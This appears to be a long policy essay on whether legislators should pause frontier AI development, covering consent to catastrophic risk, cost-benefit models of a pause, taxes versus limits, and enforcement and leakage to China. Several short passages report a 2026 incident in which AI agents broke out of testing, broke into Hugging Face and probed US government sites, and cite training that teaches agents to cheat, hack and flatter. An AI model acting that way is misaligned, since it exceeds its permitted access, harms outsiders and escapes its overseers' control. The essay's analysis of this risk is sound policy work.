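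Judging a risk by the harm it ends up causing can rule out ordinary activities such as air travel. If debris from planes is almost certain to kill someone, and passengers lose nothing comparable by staying on the ground, then on Endörfer's view the flights should be forbidden. He accepts that perhaps planes should not fly over homes. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma in which judging risks afterwards makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging them beforehand threatens to become ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they have to live under.

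This debate is hard to apply to a catastrophe that would kill either everyone or no one. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people puts each person in the same danger as eight billion separate 1 in 1,000 risks would, and the expected number of deaths is eight million in both cases. If the risks are separate, some people are certain to die, so Endörfer would forbid imposing them unless stopping the activity would cause a comparable loss of life. The shared risk has a 99.9% chance of killing nobody. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only when it is nearly certain that someone will suffer it, and he allows less certain harms to be discounted. His view could therefore be more lenient towards the risk of extinction than towards routine accidents. The case for forbidding a catastrophic risk has to rest on the lack of consent, the scale of the loss and the impossibility of repairing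 it.

### Whether governments can consent for their citizens

Elected governments, which voters can remove, decide whether to build dams and airports without asking everyone in the world. If a legislature approved frontier development after an open debate, it could claim to have accepted the risk for its citizens, including those who voted against it. If governments had no such power, a single objector could stop any public project.

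People also accept risks from one another because they impose similar risks themselves. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's proposal to treat ordinary dangers as a pool from which everyone draws. For example, drivers endanger pedestrians but are sometimes pedestrians themselves. Nozick noticed that this is unfair to children who die before they can benefit. The proposal fits AI development even less well, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Other people may benefit from those models, but they cannot impose the same risk in return.

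The lack of consent from people in other countries is a more serious problem. Several of the leading developers are based in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, so even unanimous approval by American voters would leave about 96% of those exposed to a global catastrophe without a say. Their governments could agree to terms by treaty, but no government can waive the rights of another country's citizens. This objection is much weaker for harms that stay within one country, such as exhaust from a data centre.

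Future people cannot vote. Governments often decide for them and may benefit them, for instance by speeding up a cure. But if a government accepts a permanent loss on their behalf, they cannot reverse it. This argument is clearest for a disaster that some people survive, because their descendants would live with the result. If the disaster killed everyone, the people alive today, about eight billion, would have a complaint, but it is less clear that future people would, because they would never exist.

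### Why a poll is not consent

Gallup reported in October 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI capabilities more slowly. This is useful evidence about what voters would support, since the wording mentions a trade-off. But the wording does not specify which rules or how much slower, so someone who favours a month of testing and someone who favours a ten-year halt could both agree.

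Even a perfectly worded poll would measure opinions about a policy for everybody, not consent. Consent is a person's permission for something that will happen to them, given with some knowledge of the terms and a real chance to refuse. If 80% of people said they were happy to take a risk, the other 20% would not have agreed to it. Likewise, a majority in favour of slower development does not prove that development violates anyone's rights.

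Public concern can also fall even when the danger doesn't. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, while models became far more capable. If people's rights depended on how frightened they were, as parts of Nozick's argument suggest, those rights would have weakened as the models grew more powerful.

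In March 2026, Social Change Lab published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100 and human extinction 14. A government that followed public pressure alone would probably act first on power and water use, where payment can compensate for much of the harm, and last on extinction, for which nobody could pay compensation.

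### Which harms money can settle

If money could fully compensate the victims, and the developer or an insurer would still be able to pay after the harm, the developer should be free to impose the risk without each outsider's consent. If either condition fails, the developer should need public permission in advance. Above some level of risk, the law should refuse permission no matter how much the developer offers to pay.

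Most break-ins like the one at Hugging Face meet the first condition, as do most frauds committed with a model's help, because companies can rebuild servers and courts can order repayment. Compensation also suits higher power bills and minor pollution. The rule doesn't cover work lost to AI, because Nozick's question arises only when someone crosses a boundary that protects another person's rights, and a translator has no right to keep her customers. A government may still help her for the reasons of fairness and insurance discussed earlier.

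Single deaths are harder to compensate, because money can support a victim's family but cannot make up for the victim's loss. Societies still allow driving and flying, with precautions, because the risk to each person is small and people would lose a great deal if they were banned. Regulators could treat small risks of death from AI the same way. They should not treat an engineered pandemic or a large loss of control this way, because one such event could kill millions and destroy the institutions that would arrange compensation.

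A developer might offer to pay everyone in advance, which was Nozick's third option. Suppose people would accept an average of $1,000 each for a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Paying eight billion people would cost $8 trillion. A company worth $800 billion could offer each person only $100, even if it sold everything it owned. If the risk were one in a million and the price fell in proportion, the total would be $8 billion, which such a company could pay. Some people would still refuse, so the price would be imposed on them. But the calculation shows why the probability matters even for a harm that nobody could repair. The law can tolerate a tiny risk of catastrophe, as it does with other technologies, while forbidding a larger one that no payment could justify.

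## Weighing what a pause costs against the risk it removes

A pause would delay the benefits of AI and might lower the chance of a catastrophe. To compare the two, a legislator needs them in the same units, either by putting a dollar value on the lives at risk or by measuring the harm from delay in lives. Both methods depend on the size of the risk and on how much of it a pause would remove. Nobody knows either number, but a legislator can work out how large they would have to be for a pause to be worthwhile.

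### What a smaller risk is worth

When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value a life at about $10 million. This figure applies to small risks spread over many people, not to anyone's certain death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies it to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person exposed, which is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). If the danger is ten to twenty years away, people could spread the cost by paying 5% to 10% of their income each year.

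Spending on safety is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk, so Jones's model includes the effect of the spending. In his baseline case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now, and safety work can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

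Jones has no data on how well such spending works, so he ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, for example, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the runs, and the average was 8.1%. In 33% of the runs the best amount was nothing, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, spending nothing would be best. The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that spending is worthwhile.

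Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison makes spending large sums on AI safety look less outlandish, though he concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount for Covid.

These results support spending on safety, but they support a pause only if it would reduce the risk more cheaply than alternatives such as research, better security or testing before release. Jones assumes that AI will be developed, and at the end he raises the idea of a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

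Suppose a one-year pause would cost each American $850 in lost income, or 1% of GDP, and would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That cut is worth $10,000 to each of them, far more than the pause would cost. But suppose $100 billion of safety research, about $300 a person, would achieve the same cut. The research is better value, and it may leave less risk for a pause to remove. If a pause after the research removed only another 0.005 percentage points, worth $500 a person, it would no longer be worth the $850.

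The comparison reverses if safety researchers lack time rather than money. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), written in a personal capacity by an Anthropic employee, distinguishes progress in making AI safe, the ability to measure its risks, and the ability to hold back its development. A pause directly supplies only the third, so most of its value depends on how much it helps the other two.

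The economic cost of a pause is also smaller than the spending it would stop. Yglesias (2026) points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. If developers cancelled $500 billion of projects and the same engineers, builders and power stations produced $400 billion of other things, the immediate loss would be $100 billion. The larger cost would come later, from delays to discoveries that AI would have made.

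### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones had asked nearly the opposite question in 2024. If AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone, how large a chance should people accept? He summarised the answer in a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value. With log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and decades of 10% growth are so valuable that people should accept a risk of up to 33%. For people who are more averse to risk, the limit falls to 2% or less. In one of the cases Jones uses, the first doubling of income provides half of the total possible benefit from unlimited growth, and the second provides a quarter. Someone who is already comfortable would therefore rather have more years of life than more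 things to buy.

If AI also halved death rates, however, Jones finds that even the more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because someone concerned only with their own survival should be indifferent between dying of cancer and dying because of AI. The case against delay is therefore stronger when it rests on medical advances than on higher income.

The 10% growth rate now looks high. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI to become enormously more capable but still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% instead. In a summer 2026 article, translated on the Chinese site Huxiu, Jones himself writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost everything, but that the tasks it cannot yet do will hold the economy back for some time. According to an author's note,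 he has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, after he produced both results above.

The people who decide whether to go ahead may also be unusually willing to take risks. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk averse than other people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher one. This is another reason not to leave the choice to developers, who gain much more from going ahead than the average person does.

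Jones compared having AI now with never having it, so neither the 33% nor the 25% is enough to decide whether to pause. Someone who would accept a 25% risk rather than give up AI forever might still wait a year to lower that risk to 20%.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the idea that AI could destroy humanity with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building AI much more capable than people is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for ageing, a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

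Bostrom's simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence and never launching it. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and a successful launch would stop ageing and hold their chance of dying at 1 in 1,400 a year. They could then expect to live another 1,400 years. Even if the launch had a 97% chance of killing them immediately, their life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have without it. Bostrom does not conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The comparison leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch, and it treats the 1,000th extra year as equal in value to the first.

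Bostrom's later models account for progress in safety, a preference for earlier benefits, the diminishing value of extra years, and the possibility that life after superintelligence is better as well as longer. In these models, high risks are still often worth taking. Giving extra weight to the people who are worst off shortens the best delay further. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The argument for pausing late is that safety work may go faster once researchers can study the actual system. This gives little support to a long halt now, and Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

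These conclusions assume that only people now alive count, that a well-behaved superintelligence would soon end ageing, and that ordinary medicine would not do so first. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence could make a much longer wait worthwhile, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. That is a serious gap, because people who could expect to live for centuries anyway would have good reason to wait.

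The average also hides a conflict between generations. A man of 80 has roughly a 5% chance of dying in the next year, so if he thinks only of himself, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about five percentage points. A healthy ten-year-old's chance of dying is about 1 in 10,000, so almost any reduction is worth a year's wait. In a reply to readers of the paper, Bostrom says that people have reason to favour a later launch for their children's sake and an earlier one for their parents'.

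Häggström, who compared AI development to driving through fog, is blunter in *Full speed ahead*. He reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Another response, *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts that superintelligence could end ageing quickly. But it warns that a failed launch could be worse than a failed surgery, because it could lead to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent rule by one's political enemies.

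The largest omission from Bostrom's analysis is future generations. He says in his preface that he had planned to examine timing with the aim of minimising the risk of extinction, but left this out for length. He also says he would not defend counting only the living as the correct view overall. If future people count equally and humanity could last for millions of years, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs a year of deaths from disease. Defenders of Bostrom's approach reply that the interests of everyone now alive would then count for almost nothing.

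A legislature can take a view between these positions. Jones also counts the welfare of one future generation the same size as the present one, and finds that the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

### The break-even for a year's delay

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would allow 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so to prevent as many expected deaths as it allows, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points (30 million divided by 8.2 billion).

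Whether that is a lot depends on the size of the initial risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). The table gives the share of the initial risk that a pause would have to remove to break even.

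| Initial risk of extinction | One-year pause | Five-year pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |
| 5% | 7% | 37% | 73% |
| 10% | 4% | 18% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 4% | 7% |

At an initial risk of 1%, a one-year pause has to remove slightly more risk than Jones's baseline spending programme removes in ten years to be worthwhile. At 50%, it has to remove only a very small fraction of the risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey of researchers, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that regulating AI too much does minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little. That is right if the risk is 10% or more and a pause would reduce it appreciably. At 1%, the two mistakes could do similar harm.

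The break-even also suggests that a pause should end when another year would remove less than 0.37 percentage points of risk. Suppose the initial risk is 10% and each year of safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year removes 2 points, the second 1.6, the eighth 0.42 and the ninth 0.34, so the pause should last eight years. It would result in 240 million deaths and reduce the expected number of deaths from extinction by about 680 million. If the initial risk were 1%, the first year would remove only 0.2 points, so the pause should not begin.

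Nobody has measured the one-fifth, and informed people differ widely on how fast the risk would fall. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he rejects the idea that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and he wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible. If he is right, a short pause might achieve little by itself, and the five- and ten-year columns are the relevant ones.

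The calculation leaves out a good deal. These omissions make a pause look worse than it is:

- AI may not halve deaths. If there is only a one in four chance that it would, the break-even falls to about 0.09 points.
- AI can save people only if it doesn't kill them first. At a 50% risk of extinction, the expected cost of delay is 15 million lives, not 30 million, and the break-even is 0.18 points.
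- Medical researchers can still use existing models during a pause.
- Most people who die in a given year are old. If those whom AI would save have 10 years left on average, and the whole population has 40, counting years of life instead of lives reduces the break-even to 0.09 points.
- Future people do not count. Including one more generation of 8.2 billion would halve the figure.
- A pause might also prevent disasters that fall short of extinction.

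Other simplifications make a pause look better than it is. AI could relieve poverty and illness as well as prevent deaths. If it ended nearly all deaths, as in Bostrom's hopeful case, the risk reduction needed to justify a pause would double from 0.37 to 0.73 points. A pause could also increase the risk if careful developers obeyed it and careless ones did not, so the 0.37 points must be a net reduction.

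A pause could lead to many deaths even if AI's medical benefits arrived slowly. If AI took twenty years to halve the death rate, a one-year delay would push the whole improvement back by a year. The lives lost would be spread over two decades but would add up to about 30 million, unless other medicine caught up in the meantime.

For anyone who puts the risk of extinction at several percent, the deaths from a short delay are not a decisive objection to a pause. It is more doubtful whether a pause would reduce the risk at all.

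### Why a limit can work better than a tax

A regulator who wants less of something dangerous can tax it, as Pigou proposed, or limit the amount. If the regulator knew everything, the two would give the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator doesn't know how much it will cost companies to cut back. If the harm from each extra unit and its value to the company both change at a constant rate, a limit does better when the harm rises faster than the value falls, and a tax does better when the harm rises more slowly.

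Suppose a developer is choosing how many units of computing power to use in training. Each of the first 50 units adds $10 million of expected harm, and each unit after that adds $100 million because the model becomes much more dangerous. The regulator sets a tax of $30 million a unit, expecting the developer to stop at 50. But the developer values computing power more than the regulator thought. The 51st unit is worth about $50 million to it, and the value does not fall to $30 million until the 70th, so it pays the tax and uses 70. The last 20 units are worth about $800 million to the developer but add $2 billion of expected harm. A limit of 50 units would have prevented this net loss of about $1.2 billion.

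If each unit did $30 million of harm regardless of how many the developer used, the tax would be exactly right. The developer would use 70 units, each worth at least the harm it did. A limit of 50 would waste $200 million, because the 20 forbidden units would be worth $800 million and do only $600 million of harm. Ordinary pollution from a data centre is closer to this case.

Catastrophic risk seems more likely to have the steep shape, since a somewhat more capable model could be the first one able to escape human control. But the regulator is unsure where the steep part begins. That uncertainty does not favour a limit over a tax in Weitzman's analysis, because a regulator who misjudges only the harm will err by the same amount with either.

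A pause is a limit set at roughly the level of today's best models. Weitzman's reasoning supports having some limit, but not necessarily that one. If the danger rises sharply just above current capabilities, a pause is about right. If it rises sharply only well above them, a higher limit would be better, because a pause now would give up safe progress.

### Restricting the most dangerous uses first

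In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, and Todd Lensman make the most developed economic argument for going slowly. They model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have switched could not then switch back. Waiting provides information because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one.

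Suppose a power grid operator can earn an extra $1 billion by adopting an AI system a year early, but there is a 10% chance that a dangerous fault will appear during that year. If the operator has already installed the system, it won't be able to remove it, and the fault will cause $20 billion in damage. The expected cost of adopting early is therefore $2 billion, more than the $1 billion gain, so the operator should wait. If it could switch the system off as soon as the fault appeared, before any damage was done, it should adopt early.

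In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance that a disaster is coming at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so after 20 years without a disaster the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%. They assume that a disaster would do harm worth one to five times an industry's output and that half the industries using AI could not go back to the old technology. The best policy is then to spread AI slowly at first and faster later, reaching full adoption after about 40 years. If the new technology improves faster, full adoption should take nearly 60 years. Adoption should be slower in that case because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come.

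The dates are less reliable than the reasoning. The example starts with AI no more productive than the old technology, so waiting loses nothing in the early years. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people care only about average outcomes, not about risk itself. They model harms as losses of output and acknowledge that extinction may need different treatment.

Companies in the model adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the harm. A tax can correct this, but it may have to be very high. In the slower-growth example, if a disaster would cost four times an industry's output and the companies would bear half of that cost, the right initial tax is about 71% of everything the industry produces with AI.

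A single tax rate for all industries delays adoption everywhere, but the first industries to adopt will still be those where companies themselves have least to lose, and these may be the most dangerous for everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which can ruin democracy but be profitable for social media platforms. They therefore consider temporary bans in the most harmful sectors, with free use elsewhere, and prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation.

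This is much narrower than a pause. It would let a law firm use AI while keeping it out of a power station's controls until regulators had more evidence. But it only restricts where people use a model, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's own testing. Preventing harms that arise inside the laboratory requires limits on training or internal work.

### Acemoglu and Gans on learning from use

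Acemoglu (2026) returned to the subject after the break-ins of 2026, in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He thinks companies have produced "distorted intelligence" by training models to score well on narrow measures, such as user approval or completed tasks, and he gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example. He compares current models to cars with powerful engines and faulty brakes, which nobody should rely on until they are roadworthy. He would confine models to clearly defined fields, such as legal work.

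In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) answers questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in early October. Gans agrees that the agents were doing what their training rewarded, but thinks they were both distorted and highly intelligent. He mainly objects to what he calls "walls on use". He argues that under such rules most people would never have tried AI, and only a few organisations would be able to experiment with it. He admits he is biased, because he has a start-up that he thinks cautious regulators would have blocked. He would rather deal with harms after they appear, as societies do with harmful people.

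*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, summarises a more formal reply that Gans had already made to Acemoglu and Lensman. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about AI's dangers at the same speed however little they use it. Gans points out that some harms come to light only through use. In that case, a delay postpones the discovery as well as the harm, and going slowly helps only if adoption is hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman had noted that early use might teach people about the risks, which could justify trials in a few industries.

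The Hugging Face incident partly supports both economists. OpenAI learned how its agents behaved by running them, which supports Gans. But the agents got out, and outsiders bore some of the harm, which supports the other side. A small trial with effective containment would give both economists much of what they want.

Where they still differ, the answer depends on whether someone can undo the harm. A law firm can stop using a faulty AI research assistant right away, so it is reasonable to fix problems there as they appear. A developer that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back, so waiting for a disaster would be a poor way to learn that the model is dangerous.

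## Checking whether a pause could be enforced and put to use

A pause is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk, and it might not. Developers could evade it or move abroad, a rival could take the lead, or researchers could learn too little in a year to make the next model safer. A legislator therefore has to ask who and what a proposed pause covers, how inspectors would catch a violation, where the work would go, what people would do with the time, and what would end the pause.

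### What the advocates want

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the main developers, who would use the time to write shared safety rules. They wanted governments to step in if the companies did not act quickly. No large developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July.

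The same institute organised a shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Tying the ban to conditions makes more sense than setting an end date, since nobody knows how long the safety work will take. But the statement does not define broad consensus or include a plan for enforcing the ban.

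Other advocates of a pause have tried to write an enforceable plan. ControlAI, a campaign group, published a plan in 2024 to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, with national licences for large training runs and an international body to oversee them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades, drafted a full international agreement in November 2025, to be led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 took. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor their use. People could keep using existing models. The drafters expect members to put pressure on countries that refuse to join and, as a last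 resort, to use force.

The main argument for a treaty like this is that a government can lift an unnecessary pause, but nobody can take back a superintelligence that has escaped control. Governments have to make the decision because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) adds that countries have held back from dangerous technologies before, for example by restricting nuclear tests and biological weapons. He thinks an immediate pause is neither feasible nor quite warranted, and prefers that governments agree now on the warning signs that would trigger one. Holly Elmore, a founder of the campaign group PauseAI, replies beneath his essay that calling a pause unrealistic helps make it unrealistic.

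### What inspectors could check

A training run is easier to detect than most software work because it needs thousands of expensive chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Few companies can make the chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for printing the most advanced ones, so governments have only a few places to watch.

The limits in MIRI's draft are consistent with each other. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at peak and perhaps 4 × 10^14 in practice. Sixteen of them would therefore do about 2 × 10^23 in a year and need five years to reach the forbidden 10^24. A company with 1,000 chips could reach that total in a month, which is why inspectors would concentrate on clusters of that size and leave small ones alone.

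But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10^24 calculations would take about 10^23 after two years, and sixteen unregistered chips could train it in less than seven months. A fixed limit on computing power would then allow people to train models as capable as the ones it was meant to block. Lowering the limit every year would bring more and more ordinary computers under inspection. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts some research, which is much harder to police because people can develop ideas without a dedicated facility and may come across them while working on something else.

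In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023), then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discusses how a pause with gaps could go wrong. He writes that if everyone shared his views, there would be a worldwide pause on making general AI more capable, building more hardware for it, and researching better algorithms. But he expected campaigners to get a "partial pause" instead. It might cover only some countries, so that researchers moved elsewhere. It might ban large training runs but allow better chips and algorithms, so that progress was extremely fast once the ban ended. Or it might depend on honesty, so that the people most worried about the risks obeyed while the least worried went ahead.

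Karnofsky's view of a partial pause depended on its form. He thought an American law against training runs above the level of the best existing models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no foreign agreement, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next president was likely to overturn it. He held both opinions with little confidence. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. This makes his support for a pause more notable, though he ends by favouring a compromise that the companies found easier to accept, in which developers promise in advance to stop if their models become dangerous before the safeguards are ready.

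### Where the work would go

Economists call it leakage when a restriction moves an activity instead of ending it. A factory that closes in one country because of a carbon tax may reopen in another and emit just as much. With frontier AI, the worry is mainly about China. Amodei gives three reasons for thinking stopping is undesirable as well as infeasible: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely.

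Of Amodei's arguments against a pause, only the one about authoritarian states concerns leakage, where development continues in places the pause doesn't cover. That argument counts much more against an American pause than against one that China had joined and inspectors could verify. A pause would also delay AI's benefits, which has to be weighed against the reduction in risk. Someone can believe that safe AI is possible and still think that its builders need another five years. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on a verified agreement being out of reach. He does want the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

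Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the risks of advanced AI, makes the argument about China more carefully in the comments on Sharpe's essay. He accepts that governments can and should stop their own companies from building something that could overthrow the government. But he argues that if the United States slows down without an agreement, it and China will be closer together when the most dangerous models arrive, and neither will feel able to stop and check them. He compares a unilateral pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons and hoping for the best.

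The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in 2023, when he summarised a debate about an AI pause. Careful developers with a lead can use it to be cautious, but if they use it up now, on models that are not very dangerous, they will have no lead left when caution matters most. He called the alternative a "surgical pause", which starts when models are close to dangerous and lasts about as long as the lead.

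If American developers are seven months ahead and stop for a year, Chinese developers working at full speed will end the year five months ahead. But if the Chinese developers had been relying on copying American models and slow to half speed without them, they will gain only six months, and the Americans will keep a one-month lead. A commenter called Larks raises the possibility of such a slowdown in reply to Shulman. Larks also suggests that China might get so far ahead that it felt safe enough to be careful, or that it might pause too because it had less reason to hurry. Shulman thinks those two outcomes are less likely. He sees some truth in the point about copying but expects the gap to narrow anyway.

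The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the gap from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which used scores from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Such scores can converge because voters can no longer tell good answers apart, even if one model is still much better at tasks such as breaking into computers.

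Abiri uses the figure to argue against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. He argues that if a lead vanishes within months, deregulation gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. He also argues that clear rules often help companies and attract investment. This second argument has less support because, as he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation deals with environmental rules, and the car industry may be a poor guide to AI.

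Fast catch-up is a good reason not to abolish safety testing to gain a few months, but it also weakens the case for a pause by one country. If Chinese developers are only months behind, they could overtake American developers during any pause long enough to be useful. Abiri's evidence supports rules that delay a developer by weeks, and an agreement that binds both countries, more strongly than it supports a pause by the United States alone.

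### Slowing the other side

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls appeal to supporters of a pause because slower rivals leave American developers more time to be careful. If the controls turned a lead of seven months into fourteen, American developers could stop for a year and still be two months ahead. But smugglers have carried chips into China, and Chinese developers have rented them in other countries. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, outside the supply chain that the inspectors MIRI proposes would depend on, and may make its government less willing to sign any agreement.

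Members of an agreement could also restrict trade with countries that stay outside it. The Montreal Protocol restricted its members' trade with non-members in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a carbon price put a small tariff on all imports from countries without a carbon price. In his model, this could hold together a large group of members.

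Tariffs might persuade a country that wants AI mainly for its economy. If ignoring the pause earns it $100 billion a year and tariffs cost it $150 billion, it should join. But a government that expects AGI to decide the next war would not give it up over $150 billion, and it would be most tempted to cheat when the agreement mattered most. Tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, so they might not last as long as the pause.

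Diplomacy has so far produced much less than a pause would need. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety. Amodei applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

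On 9 November, according to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they promise outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings about serious incidents. It sets no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A hotline and shared warnings could help build the trust needed for inspections, but none of these agreements obliges anyone to stop training a model.

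### How leakage affects other rules

Every rule that costs developers money gives them some reason to leave, but how strong that reason is depends on how the cost compares with the cost of moving. Suppose moving a project abroad would cost a developer $1 billion in lost staff and delays. The developer would not move to avoid $200 million in safety tests, but it might move to avoid a two-year pause that would cost it $5 billion. Leakage is therefore a stronger objection to a pause than to most of the alternatives.

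How easily developers can avoid a rule also depends on what it applies to. If a government requires approval before anyone sells a model to its citizens, foreign developers need approval too, and a domestic developer can't avoid the rule by moving its data centres. A liability rule can reach a foreign company that has property or customers in the country where the harm happened. A tax on training is easier to avoid, because a developer can train abroad and sell the model at home, unless the government also charges the tax on imported models. Developers can avoid rules about work inside a laboratory in the same way. None of these measures does much about a foreign model that anyone can download, because its developer may have no business in the country where the model does harm.

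Legislators should be suspicious when people use the argument that "China will do it anyway" against every rule. A rival's progress is a reason to avoid an expensive rule that the rival won't follow, but it doesn't justify letting a domestic developer break into other companies' computers, since that gives the country no advantage.

### What researchers would do with the time

Opponents of a pause have argued since 2023 that it would hold back the research it is supposed to help. Alignment researchers try to make AI do what people intend, and like other engineers they learn by testing ideas and correcting what goes wrong. Before large language models, they had little to test. They wrote theory and ran toy experiments, much of which has turned out to have little bearing on the systems companies built. On this view, a pause would confine researchers to models they already know how to control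 and keep them from discovering the problems of the next ones.

This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Even then, Karnofsky thought researchers could learn a huge amount from the best existing models, and the models of 2026 give them plenty to study. METR's investigators had only six days to study the attack on Hugging Face, and the field has not finished learning from it. A pause that leaves existing models in use would let researchers spend years on such cases.

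The argument still implies that a pause is useful only for a limited time. Suppose researchers must solve ten problems, seven that show up in today's models and three that appear only in more capable ones. A pause helps with the seven, but once researchers have solved them, another year achieves much less. It then makes more sense to train a slightly better model, carefully, and look for the next problem. Bostrom's case for pausing late rests on the same idea.

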